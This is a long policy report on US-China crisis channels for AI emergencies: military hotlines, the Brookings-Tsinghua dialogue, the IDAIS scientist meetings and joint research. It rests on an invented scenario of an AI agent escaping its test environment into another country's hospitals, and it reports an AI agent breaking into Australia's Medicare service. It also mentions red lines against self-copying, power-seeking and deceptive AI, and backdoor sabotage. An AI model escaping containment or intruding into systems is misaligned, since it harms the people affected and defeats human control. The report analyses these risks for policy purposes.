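On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft over the South China Sea. The crew of the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China detained them. There was no defence link yet, but there was a presidential line. Pacific Forum (2022), a research institute, says nobody used it, whereas *Call me maybe*, an investigation for the charity Founders Pledge, says the Americans tried it repeatedly without success.

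Accounts of the delay differ too. Freeman and McFarland write in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026) that the Chinese Foreign Ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador, whereas Pacific Forum says that China answered no calls for 24 hours. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, eventually traced her Chinese counterpart to a barbecue in Argentina and got the Argentines to take a phone to him. She implored him to tell his leaders to take the American call, according to Geographical's *Why the US and China's relationship is vital*.

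In 2001 the ministry did not answer the ambassador either, so equipment was not the main problem. Officials' lack of permission to talk probably explains much of the first day's silence. Freeman and McFarland point out that junior Chinese officials who talk directly to a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence, so they wait until the leadership has settled on a response. But Wang Xue of Nanjing University, quoted in China Brief's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, writes that China deliberately delays communication to show resolve and apply pressure. Both explanations may apply to the same twelve hours of silence, and the American embassy had no way to distinguish between them.

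The failure of August 2022 was more clearly a political choice. China publicly suspended military talks and other dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, both tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and failed. The two militaries did not restore high-level communication until a video call in December 2023, about sixteen months later, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*.

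On 4 February 2023 an American F-22 shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. China's defence ministry said later that week that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told Fortune that equipment was not to blame. A lack of permission to talk does not explain the refusal very well either, because the ministry defended it in public. Washington had also withheld contact to show displeasure that week, by cancelling the secretary of state's trip to Beijing over the balloon.

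An older case, the accidental American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, is closer to an AI emergency than any of these. President Clinton called to apologise, but by Freeman and McFarland's account President Jiang Zemin refused the call for several days. Clinton was trying to tell an angry rival that serious harm had been an accident, as country A would need to do in the invented emergency.

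China has sometimes answered, as in the autumn of 2020, when Milley used the defence link to reassure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump was not about to start a military crisis before the American election. China Brief concludes that Beijing answers when it fears escalation, and that its silence means it sees no immediate threat.

If that is right, Beijing may respond to a call about an AI agent that is still doing damage, even though it did not respond to an apology for past damage. But it would be a mistake to rely on this. It is easy to decide afterwards which crises frightened Beijing, and in an AI emergency the leaders may not know how worried to be until someone explains the problem to them.

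### Ruhl on why the lines fail

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, argued in 2024 that the hotlines have problems beyond unanswered calls. He said their procedures would be too slow for a fast-moving crisis even if both governments wanted to talk, and that the lines were not designed to survive an attack or the wider effects of a major war. *Call me maybe*, which his work built on, lists cyber operations among the things that could cut the lines off. An AI agent loose in a telecommunications network might also disable the line officials needed to discuss it.

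Ruhl wants the two countries to agree on when they should use a hotline, set up a faster dedicated channel and protect the equipment. He has also proposed a text-only line, which Freeman and McFarland endorse. The person on duty could confirm receipt of a message without formally replying, and so would not need a leader's approval. This would be an improvement on an unanswered call, because country B would know that country A had received its question about the agent in B's hospitals. B would still not know whether the agent was there by accident.

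In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) suggested either a dedicated line for AI incidents or an explicit agreement to discuss them on existing lines. He warned that setting up a line is not enough, because both sides have to use it. The record favours a dedicated line, because China has repeatedly cut military contacts over Taiwan. An AI warning that depended on those contacts would not get through during the next such dispute, even one unrelated to AI.

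### Does a hotline encourage risk?

Many Chinese strategists think that a reliable hotline would make the United States more reckless, a view Freeman and McFarland call "seatbelts for speeders". American ships and aircraft already operate close to China, and the strategists argue that commanders may go closer if they know a phone call can settle a collision. Without a hotline, the danger gives them a reason to stay away. Tan Kefei, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, complained more bluntly that Washington should not say it wants a hotline while it "keeps boosting its military presence" in the region (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2021).

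Some Chinese scholars consider the Cold War a poor model. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, while China is weaker than the United States and cannot safely be as open. He still supports a line between regional commanders. Other Chinese analysts doubt that a phone line can do much about the underlying dispute.

The United States replies that ships and aircraft will meet anyway, and that a lack of communication makes one side more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. A senior official said in the White House's *Background Press Call on the Bilateral Relationship* (2024) that military communication matters most when tensions are high. Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's senior official for Asia, accused China of opening and closing channels simply to show whether it was pleased. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official,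 goes further in Semafor's *What Beijing wants in exchange for returning Washington's calls*, saying that Beijing treats a hotline as a bargaining chip.

The seatbelt theory is coherent, but the record gives it little support. By Tan's own account, the American presence was growing in years when the hotline barely worked, so the lack of a reliable line does not seem to have deterred the Americans. They might have come closer still with a better line, but nobody can check. American confidence in the Cold War precedent also deserves some doubt. *Call me maybe* found little firm evidence that hotlines prevent escalation. In 1983, when Moscow misread a NATO exercise called Able Archer as possible preparation for an attack, neither side is known to have used the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

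The Chinese objection could also apply to AI. If American companies kept running poorly contained agents, and Washington followed each break-in with a courteous call, Beijing could reasonably complain that the hotline was reducing the consequences of carelessness. One answer is to require the caller to make the same promises that country B wanted in the invented case, and to explain later what had changed to prevent a repeat.

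### The memorandum of September 2026

At the Washington summit in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). China's statement on the summit was one page long and short on detail, as ABC News noted in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Neither government has published a draft of the memorandum, so it is unclear whether it would shorten the 24 hours for a reply or change who may call.

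Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to continue the work, and discussed extra channels and faster ways to communicate. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) names as participants Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy director in the Chinese military's office for international cooperation. Carras and Wang manage the relationship between the two militaries but would not decide what to do in a crisis.

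China's defence ministry called this the working group's fourth meeting (Xinhua, *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.*, 2026). The Pentagon describes the meeting as annual, and Freeman and McFarland date the group to 2020, which suggests that it did not meet in about three of the seven years.

Neither government appears to have announced a signing by early December. In mid-November the two sides were still negotiating and hoped to finish before the Shenzhen summit, according to *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), a summary of South China Morning Post reporting in the Russian magazine Profile. It attributes the slow progress to disagreements inside the American administration, so Beijing's reluctance may not be the main obstacle this time. Routine contacts continue, and naval officers from both countries held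 safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But relations were fairly good that week, so the talks don't show whether contacts would continue when relations are bad, as they were during the earlier failures.

### What different participants could change

Choosing better participants would help most where the person who answers lacks the authority to speak for their side. An American defence secretary naturally calls the Chinese defence minister, but China Brief pointed out in 2024 that the minister, Dong Jun, did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Even if he had answered promptly, he would have had little say over what happened next.

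The side requesting a call cannot choose who answers. In 2024 the United States asked for regular calls with the commanders of China's Southern and Eastern theatres. If it could have only one, it wanted the Eastern commander, who is responsible for the area around Taiwan, according to Al Majalla's *Can a US-China military hotline stop the downward spiral?*. That September, the American commander in the Pacific got a call with the Southern commander instead.

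A more promising approach is to give fairly junior people permission in advance to discuss one narrow subject. Zhao describes a space line that lets an American operations centre warn its Chinese counterpart of imminent satellite collisions without going through the Foreign Ministry or an embassy. On the disputed China-India border, battalion and brigade commanders can call each other immediately.

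An AI desk could work on terms similar to those of the space line. Its staff would have standing permission to confirm that a warning had arrived, pass on the addresses of affected machines and say which company they had contacted. Promises about retaliation would still need a minister. The comparison is imperfect, because a satellite warning hardly requires a reply, and little public evidence shows how reliably China responds on the space line.

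Choosing a different participant would not have prevented the refusal of February 2023, because Austin asked for the right person under the rules and that person declined. In November 2024, about a year after the two presidents agreed to resume military contacts, Dong also declined to meet Austin, as Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*. Freeman and McFarland propose a nonpartisan American coordinator for China who would stay in post when the president changed. That would preserve the kind of acquaintance that the Geneva delegates lost, but knowing the caller would not make a minister take a call that his leaders want him to refuse.

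If Ratner was right that China closes channels to send a message, it may be less tempted to refuse contact through a technical desk that few people have heard of. The AI incident channel has already lost some of that obscurity because both presidents announced it, but its daily contacts could still be dull enough that neither government would gain much by suspending them.

Freeman and McFarland also give part of the credit for Milley's successful call in 2020 to Track 2 participants, people outside government who passed Chinese worries on to the Pentagon. Milley had the rank to call and a line to call on, but without those warnings he might not have known how much the Chinese military needed to hear from him.

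## Former officials and policy scholars: the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), in Beijing, have run one of the best-documented Track 2 dialogues on AI. Like the Track 2 participants who helped Milley in 2020, its named members hold no office. They kept meeting through the two-year gap in official AI talks, and some of them claim credit for the November 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

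### Who attends, and under what rules

At an online event in January 2025, several members explained how the dialogue works (transcript in Brookings Institution, *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025). Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, traced it to a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, after which Brookings proposed separate talks on AI and national security. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, then president of Brookings, helped lead the first three rounds, each a day long. By the fourteenth round, which CISS and Brookings hosted in Munich in February 2026, the teams had met about once every six months (CISS, 2026). The Berggruen and Minderoo foundations have paid for the meetings, most of which take place in third countries or online.

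Roughly 30 to 45 people attended each of the last three rounds. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, has led the American team. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 people on the Chinese team. Most are policy scholars, and two are retired senior colonels. Judging by their job titles, only one runs a technical laboratory. CISS adds that "a few important team members" preferred to stay anonymous. They may be closer to the government than the others, but an American could hardly rely on reaching them in an emergency.

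Technical people sometimes take part. CISS's report on the twelfth round (2025) lists a former head of AI testing for the US Air Force as co-chair of one session. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic chaired another, though he works on policy there.

The main rule is privacy. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said the teams met for a few years before publishing anything. He seems to have misremembered slightly, because *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) described the talks publicly after 14 months. Still, the early rounds were private enough for people to speak without an audience at home.

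Before those rounds, each team wrote memos for the other, and Meserole thought the most useful ones were about how AI systems fail. If Americans believe that Chinese engineers don't know a system is unreliable, they may expect China to deploy it and feel pressure to rush out their own. A Chinese memo describing the same failures gives them less reason to rush.

The teams also work through hypothetical crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of the scenarios and wrote their accidents so that either country could have caused them. At some in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team.

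The slowest work has been a glossary. According to CISS, the Chinese proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and the two teams reached a joint interpretation of 25. For the first terms, they compared the definitions each government's agencies already used, without trying to negotiate a common one. More recently they have worked on "loss of control". In the invented emergency, A's contact might say that the company had lost control of its agent, meaning that the agent had left its test environment. If B took this to mean that nobody could switch the agent off, B might disconnect far more than its hospitals.

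### How the members brief their governments

Little public detail exists about what the Brookings and Tsinghua teams tell officials. In the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former American official now at MIT, looked back on seven years of meetings and said that the members try to give governments ideas that officials have no time to develop, and that governments keep "total deniability" about the results. On the Chinese side, CISS says it takes on research for the foreign, science and finance ministries, so it has a regular way to reach officials.

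A fuller description comes from a different Track 2 series, which met in Thailand in May 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), the American team met with Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet with them again afterwards. One member, a former senior official, described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer" and hoped the Chinese did the same. The member assumed somebody at every meeting was collecting intelligence on the Americans but did not mind, because an intelligence report might reach Beijing faster.

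All of this can work well over months, but it depends on the former officials having old colleagues in office, and nobody in government is obliged to listen.

### Did the dialogue produce the nuclear statement?

At their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China had not said this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

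The Brookings Institution's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* says five years of the Track 2 dialogue laid the groundwork for the decision, but doesn't explain how. At the January 2025 event, Kahl said more cautiously that the members had found they agreed on the principle, and that the presidents later endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation pays for the dialogue, went further and traced the statement to the glossary. That is hard to believe, because the glossary came out in August 2024 and American officials had been pursuing the idea for well over a year.

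The best evidence for the members' claim dates from April 2024, seven months before Lima, when the Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that both teams accepted human control over "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". Anyone in Beijing could have learned from the Chinese team that its members accepted the principle. Oddly, CISS's own summary of the same nine rounds, published that month, does not mention nuclear weapons. The Chinese team may have thought the subject too sensitive to publish, or may have considered the agreement less settled than the Americans did.

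The idea came from officials. The United States, Britain and France had already committed themselves to human control over nuclear decisions, and in February 2023 Washington put similar language into a draft declaration on military AI. It removed the passage after other governments said the subject needed more discussion, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023). Before the presidents' November 2023 summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said the White House wanted to discuss the issue with China. In May 2024 Washington publicly asked Beijing to make the same pledge, as Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms* reported.

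Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the Lima statement took more than a year to negotiate. He explains that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so China had to be willing to differ from Moscow in public. He calls Track 2 talks valuable but does not credit them with the statement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) also attributes the statement to the official talks.

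This evidence is inconclusive. Sullivan worked on the official side and has reasons to emphasise it, and Sandia may have inferred a cause from the order of events, as Brookings could have done. The wording is weak evidence that the dialogue had an influence. The earlier American commitment covered human involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" a nuclear decision, whereas the Track 2 members and the two presidents referred only to the decision itself. But officials trying to persuade a reluctant partner might well have cut the text to the same few words on their own.

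The official talks in Geneva that May are evidence against the stronger claim. The Track 2 teams had been meeting for more than four years by then, yet Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" because the two delegations arrived with different expectations. Any shared understanding that the members had passed on to both governments evidently did not cover the agenda.

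The dialogue probably helped make the principle familiar and showed that some well-connected Chinese experts could accept it. There is no public evidence that it changed Beijing's position, and scholars could not remove the hardest obstacle, which was Russia. Better evidence would be a Chinese official's account of who persuaded whom, or a memo from the Chinese team that reached the people drafting the statement.

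Other Track 2 members make similar claims. One participant in the Thailand series told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have reached the agenda of the 2023 summit without such talks. Participants may overrate what their own dialogues can achieve. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people from Track 2 and AI safety work to rate twelve topics for official talks. The former officials gave only two topics, one of them nuclear risk, a better than even chance of progress, while the other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The poll is weak evidence because it covered only thirteen people, mostly Kimmel's own contacts, but the former officials had more experience of seeing such talks fail.

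### Xiao Qian's proposals

Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race* appeared in May 2026, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing. She shares LaRoche's worry that an AI failure could look like an attack, and adds that fast systems would leave governments little time to tell the difference. Besides scenario exercises and common terms, she recommends that the two countries hold exchanges on how to evaluate the safety of AI systems and set up ways to communicate about incidents whose cause is uncertain.

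The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have already tried the exercises and the terms. At the thirteenth round, in Dubai, they ran one exercise on threats from non-state actors and another on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to CISS's report on the meeting (2025). Such exercises can show how a Chinese strategist might interpret an American accident. They are less likely to reveal that a warning would go to an inbox somebody checks once a day, as it did in Australia, because the people who run the inbox do not take part.

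Evaluation exchanges would need different participants, since most members of the dialogue do not test models. But there is a strong reason to hold them, which the Thailand series illustrates. Its members acted out a case in which a software error caused one country's AI weapon to kill a pilot from the other. They realised that nobody would believe this explanation unless the country responsible had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness. A government that had shown a rival how it tests its systems would have evidence to cite when it said that an escaped agent was an accident.

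Xiao developed the ideas further that September, a few weeks before the presidents agreed on the AI incident channel. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls for a joint technical working group that meets regularly and for "designated AI emergency contact points between relevant agencies". She also describes an expertise-authority gap, though she places much of the expertise outside government, in companies, universities and safety groups. She wants government agencies to take the emergency calls, not members of the dialogue, even though she has spent seven years in it.

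### Serving officials in the room, or recommendations on paper

Some unofficial talks have closer links to government. On 25 August 2026 a Track 1.5 dialogue held its third meeting in Beijing. Participants included Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks, along with American participants such as Asia Society, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The format lets an expert explain a technical problem directly to someone who might later have to act on it. But AI shared the agenda with political trust and trade, and no American agency appears in MLex's summary. If only the Chinese side sent serving officials, the meeting could have given an American expert a useful contact in the Chinese government without giving Chinese officials one in the US government.

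The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a nonprofit in New York, relies on written recommendations instead. It has held eight rounds of a Track 2 dialogue on the digital economy, the latest over four days in Beijing in October 2025 with the China-U.S. Green Fund. The members agree on a text, and the committee has shared at least one earlier text with both governments. Officials can therefore use the recommendations without knowing anyone who attended.

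The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) recommends a high-level dialogue between leading AI laboratories and safety experts on loss of control. It also recommends contact points that "survive political transitions" and more technical experts on government delegations. These recommendations are sensible, but the text does not specify who should carry them out. None of the 24 listed delegates worked for a company that develops frontier models. Xiao was one of the delegates, which suggests that these dialogues depend on very few people. If she could no longer travel, at least two channels would be weaker.

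### Would they be useful in an emergency?

The members' greatest strength is that they stay in touch when officials do not. In September 2023, while high-level military communication was still suspended, a new Chinese member, Dong Ting, joined the glossary group. The teams met at least three more times between the Geneva talks and the presidents' agreement to resume official AI talks in May 2026, despite a change of American president. Edelman says mutual interest has kept the dialogue going without mutual trust. Hass describes its progress as "jagged", with meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by sudden improvements.

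Politics still affects them, though. Xiao admitted at the January 2025 event that new sanctions made meetings harder, and by September 2026 she was warning that researchers feared trouble with future travel if they took part. Meeting twice a year also doesn't show whether a dialogue's members would answer at 03:00, and nobody appears to have tested this with a communication check.

None of the participants has official authority. Schneider told the audience in January 2025 that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either side's military, and Edelman accepts that Track 2 can never claim more access than Track 1. Participants can also lose access when an administration changes. While Biden was president, Kahl could call people he had worked with at the Pentagon, but the political appointees among them left in January 2025. He went to Dubai that November with the same Chinese contacts and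 probably fewer American ones. The election would have had less effect on a career official who had attended the same meetings.

If a scholar in B rings a former official in A half an hour after the hospitals begin to fail, the former official will recognise the voice, take the problem seriously and perhaps know which office to call. That could save the diplomat in the invented case some time, but the former official cannot read the company's logs, say whether A's government ordered the intrusion or promise that the agent will stop by 07:00. A reassuring guess would be dangerous, because B might take it for a message from A's government, which could then deny having sent it. It would be safer to confirm only that the call was received and pass B's number to A's duty desk, if A has one.

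## Academic scientists: the International Dialogues on AI Safety and joint research

Computer scientists have technical knowledge that most former officials lack. Since 2023, senior AI researchers from China and the West have met in a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and many others know one another from writing papers together. Both kinds of contact are unofficial, because the scientists speak only for themselves.

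### Five dialogues, from Ditchley Park to London

Four professors founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS): Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The first dialogue was at Ditchley Park, an English country house, from 18 to 20 October 2023. Participants sign a joint statement at each meeting, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* credits the first statement to 19 people. The Safe AI Forum runs the series with changing partners, such as the Berggruen Institute in Venice and an Oxford University research group in London.

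The Ditchley statement mostly concerned domestic policy, recommending that governments register powerful models, track AI incidents and require outside audits of developers (IDAIS, 2023). In Beijing the following March, the scientists agreed on red lines for AI development. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, these ruled out systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators.

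The Venice meeting of September 2024 came closest to addressing emergency contacts. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls on each state to develop an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. These authorities would then write a global contingency plan together and agree on incident reporting, model registration and "tripwires", meaning warning signs that require action. An international body would bring them together, and might eventually help to enforce common standards by making market access depend on compliance.

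This is a sensible design for institutions, but it leaves out most of what a duty officer would need to know. The signatories did not specify how quickly one authority should answer another, or what each could promise on its government's behalf. They also assumed that each country would have a suitable authority, but neither the United States nor China clearly has one.

The fourth dialogue met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. AI Safety China's *Special Edition* reports that the dialogue's signatories called again for red lines, and also for research on making AI systems safe by design. The fifth dialogue was a three-day meeting in London in 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that participants asked states to treat AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, and that they expected people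 with minimal technical skill to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year.

Rival governments can discuss criminals with such abilities more easily than they can discuss each other's companies. The London signatories placed loss of control over AI systems among the challenges further ahead, but sixteen days after Tsinghua published its account, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics service.

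### Signatories who advise governments

Bengio has the clearest official role, as chair of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science written for governments. Casper and Mindermann (2026) report in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that 29 national governments support it. Officials in many countries therefore have a reason to talk to him. But his job is to assess evidence, and he works in Canada, so he would be an outsider in a crisis between the United States and China.

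It is less clear whether Yao advises the Chinese government. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists him as a dean at Tsinghua and at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Neither post makes him a government adviser, and no public source appears to confirm that he is one. He has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, so Chinese officials may well consult him anyway, but a foreign official could not count on that in an overnight emergency.

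Other scientists have had access to senior Chinese leaders. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July, he warned the World AI Conference in Shanghai that humans could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. The same week, Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, met Geoffrey Hinton and other experts. Hinton, a Nobel laureate, had signed the Beijing and Venice statements. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) includes a photograph of the meeting. Such meetings happen at the official's invitation, so a scientist can use one to explain a danger in advance but has no right to contact the official again when the danger arrives.

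Some signatories have a different kind of political standing. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed in Venice, according to Futurism. She could probably get a minister to return her call, but she could not speak for a government either.

### How often Chinese and American researchers work together

Joint research connects more people than the dialogues do, and most of them are less famous. In *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, Knight found 141 papers (2.7%) involving both American and Chinese laboratories at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The previous year's meeting had 134 such papers out of 4,497 (3.0%).

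*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and was still first in 2022, the last year with complete data. However, a large majority of American safety research had no foreign co-author.

The ranking also depends on what counts as safety. In research on bias in AI systems, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 13 papers by American and Chinese co-authors, compared with 29 by American and British co-authors. Americans also wrote more papers with Canadians and Germans than with Chinese researchers.

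Wider studies suggest a decline in collaboration that the safety figures may not show. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.4 million AI publications and found that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021. They call 2022 to 2025 a period of "strategic bifurcation". Kan and Meghjani report in *US-China tension fuels decoupling in tech research, study shows* that, across 74 technologies including AI, about a quarter of China's research collaborations now include Americans, down from more than half ten years earlier. The Strategist's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* notes that the United States is still China's largest partner, but the decline began in 2019.

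For emergency contacts, the co-authors' experience matters more than the number of joint papers, and these counts don't measure it. Two papers on containing agents could introduce the right people, while a hundred on image recognition might not include anyone who has investigated an escaped agent.

### What shared drafting builds

Two scientists who meet at a conference can exchange phone numbers, but if they write a paper together, they spend months agreeing on terms, checking each other's results and arguing over what the results mean. Each learns how the other behaves when an experiment fails, and whether the other admits mistakes. That knowledge would be useful if one of them later had to explain that an AI agent had escaped by accident. This benefit is plausible, but nobody seems to have studied whether co-authors help each other in emergencies.

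The Singapore Consensus came out of a similar process with a much larger group. On 26 April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), a committee of eight prepared a draft, sent it to everyone and revised it several times after written comments and discussion in person. The committee included Bengio, Russell, and Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan of Tsinghua.

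The text includes a table of definitions, which the drafters offered only as a guide to their own usage. That aim was much less ambitious than the Brookings-Tsinghua glossary's, and probably helped the Singapore group finish sooner.

A second meeting followed on 18 and 19 May 2026. Its steering committee had 14 members, including all eight from the original committee. The new members included Yao and Chris Meserole, who had helped start the Brookings dialogue. Relationships among these organisers are probably much stronger than among the other participants, many of whom may only have sent comments.

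The second group's contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, which compete with each other. The British government's evaluator took part, as did a research academy linked to China's industry ministry, but the list includes nobody from CAISI. An American official who wanted to use these relationships would have to ask a professor or a company for an introduction.

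Huawei's presence might have been impossible at a conference under American rules. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) describes how NeurIPS announced in March 2026 that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions and trade restrictions. Huawei is under such restrictions. Baptista reported for Reuters that China's largest federation of technology professionals called a boycott, and that NeurIPS withdrew the rule within days and apologised. A host in a third country partly protects against such exclusion, and Zhang and colleagues recommend strengthening the role of these "bridge" nations.

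The 2026 meeting also produced a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents. Three address questions that country B would ask in the invented emergency. "Traceable identity" would help B find out whose agent was in its hospitals, "auditability" would preserve a record of what it had done, and "interruptibility" would let somebody stop it. If engineers in both countries had built their agents this way, a contact could give much better answers. The principles are not binding, however, and Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that many recent incidents could have been prevented with methods that already existed.

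### Which research rivals can share

Both Singapore texts argue that competitors can share some safety work with little disadvantage to themselves, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. They cite Bucknall and colleagues, who examined the idea in more detail. One Cold War precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries benefited, and the designs were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

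Bucknall and colleagues name four risks for a government whose researchers work with a rival's:

- The work could make AI more capable everywhere, since some methods of making models safer also make them perform better.
- It could help the rival catch up, through the results themselves or through the knowledge and equipment that the partners share.
- It could expose secrets outside AI. Researchers estimating how much damage an AI system could do to a country's digital infrastructure might need to know where that infrastructure is weak.
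- It could give the rival an opportunity for sabotage, such as hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

They then assess four research areas for these risks and judge that rivals can share verification and protocols more easily than infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made about an AI system or the computers it runs on, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Because the claim is already known, confirming it need not teach a rival how to build anything. But some mathematical methods of checking software can uncover properties its developers didn't know about, and inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security. A partner could also design a flaw into the checking method and use it to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in the open and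 paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and good practices, including standards for reporting AI incidents. This area scores best on all four risks, because the parties write down what they already know and don't need access to each other's models. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have often used standard-setting to promote their own interests, which can lower the scientific quality of the standards.

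Infrastructure, meaning shared software tools and computing clusters, is riskier because it has so many uses. A cluster for large safety experiments could also train a dangerous model, and a partner could tamper with common software. The risk varies a good deal, though. General testing software such as Britain's *Inspect* reveals little about the country that wrote it.

Evaluations are tests of what a model can do. A good test of a dangerous ability often depends on techniques for getting the best performance out of the model, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. The test also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress. Joint testing may require access to the models. Bucknall and colleagues see less danger in tests for false or biased answers, or in research on what makes a test reliable.

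They add that rivals should not necessarily avoid the two harder areas. They compare only the risks and deliberately leave the benefits to later work. The most useful shared experience for an emergency might be testing how agents misbehave, which belongs to one of the harder areas. A government that chose subjects by risk alone could end up with scientists who know each other well but have never studied a misbehaving agent together.

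None of the 22 authors works at a Chinese institution. A Chinese team might have ranked the risks differently. For instance, data centre inspections could look more threatening to a government trying to build its own chips under foreign export controls.

### Trying the verdict on an incident report

The Medicare case offers a simple test of the judgement on protocols. Suppose the United States and China had agreed on a standard incident report before June 2026, and the OpenAI agent had entered a Chinese ministry's system instead of an Australian one. The report might cover much of what country B needed to know in the invented case, such as which machines the agent had reached and who could stop it. Scientists from the two countries could write those questions in an afternoon without revealing a secret, as Bucknall and colleagues would expect.

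Completing the form would be harder, because an honest report would reveal to Beijing some of what an unreleased American model could do. It would also describe the flaw that let the agent in, which other Chinese systems might share, and any passwords the agent had found. American security agencies might want to keep the model's abilities secret, and China would be unhappy to learn that the Americans knew about the flaw and the passwords.

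The verdict is therefore right about writing a protocol but too optimistic about using one. Bucknall and colleagues partly anticipate this by saying that an incident standard must specify what information goes to whom. One answer is to send a short first report with only the facts needed to limit the damage, then a fuller one after officials have decided what to release.

The political danger has been more obvious so far. The two governments still have not published a threshold for their AI incident channel, while people from American and Chinese companies have already contributed to the Singapore principles on agents. Scientists may therefore be able to draft a form well before their governments are ready to adopt it. Casper and Mindermann list shared incident reporting as a common interest of countries and companies.

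### Would a professor be useful at 03:00?

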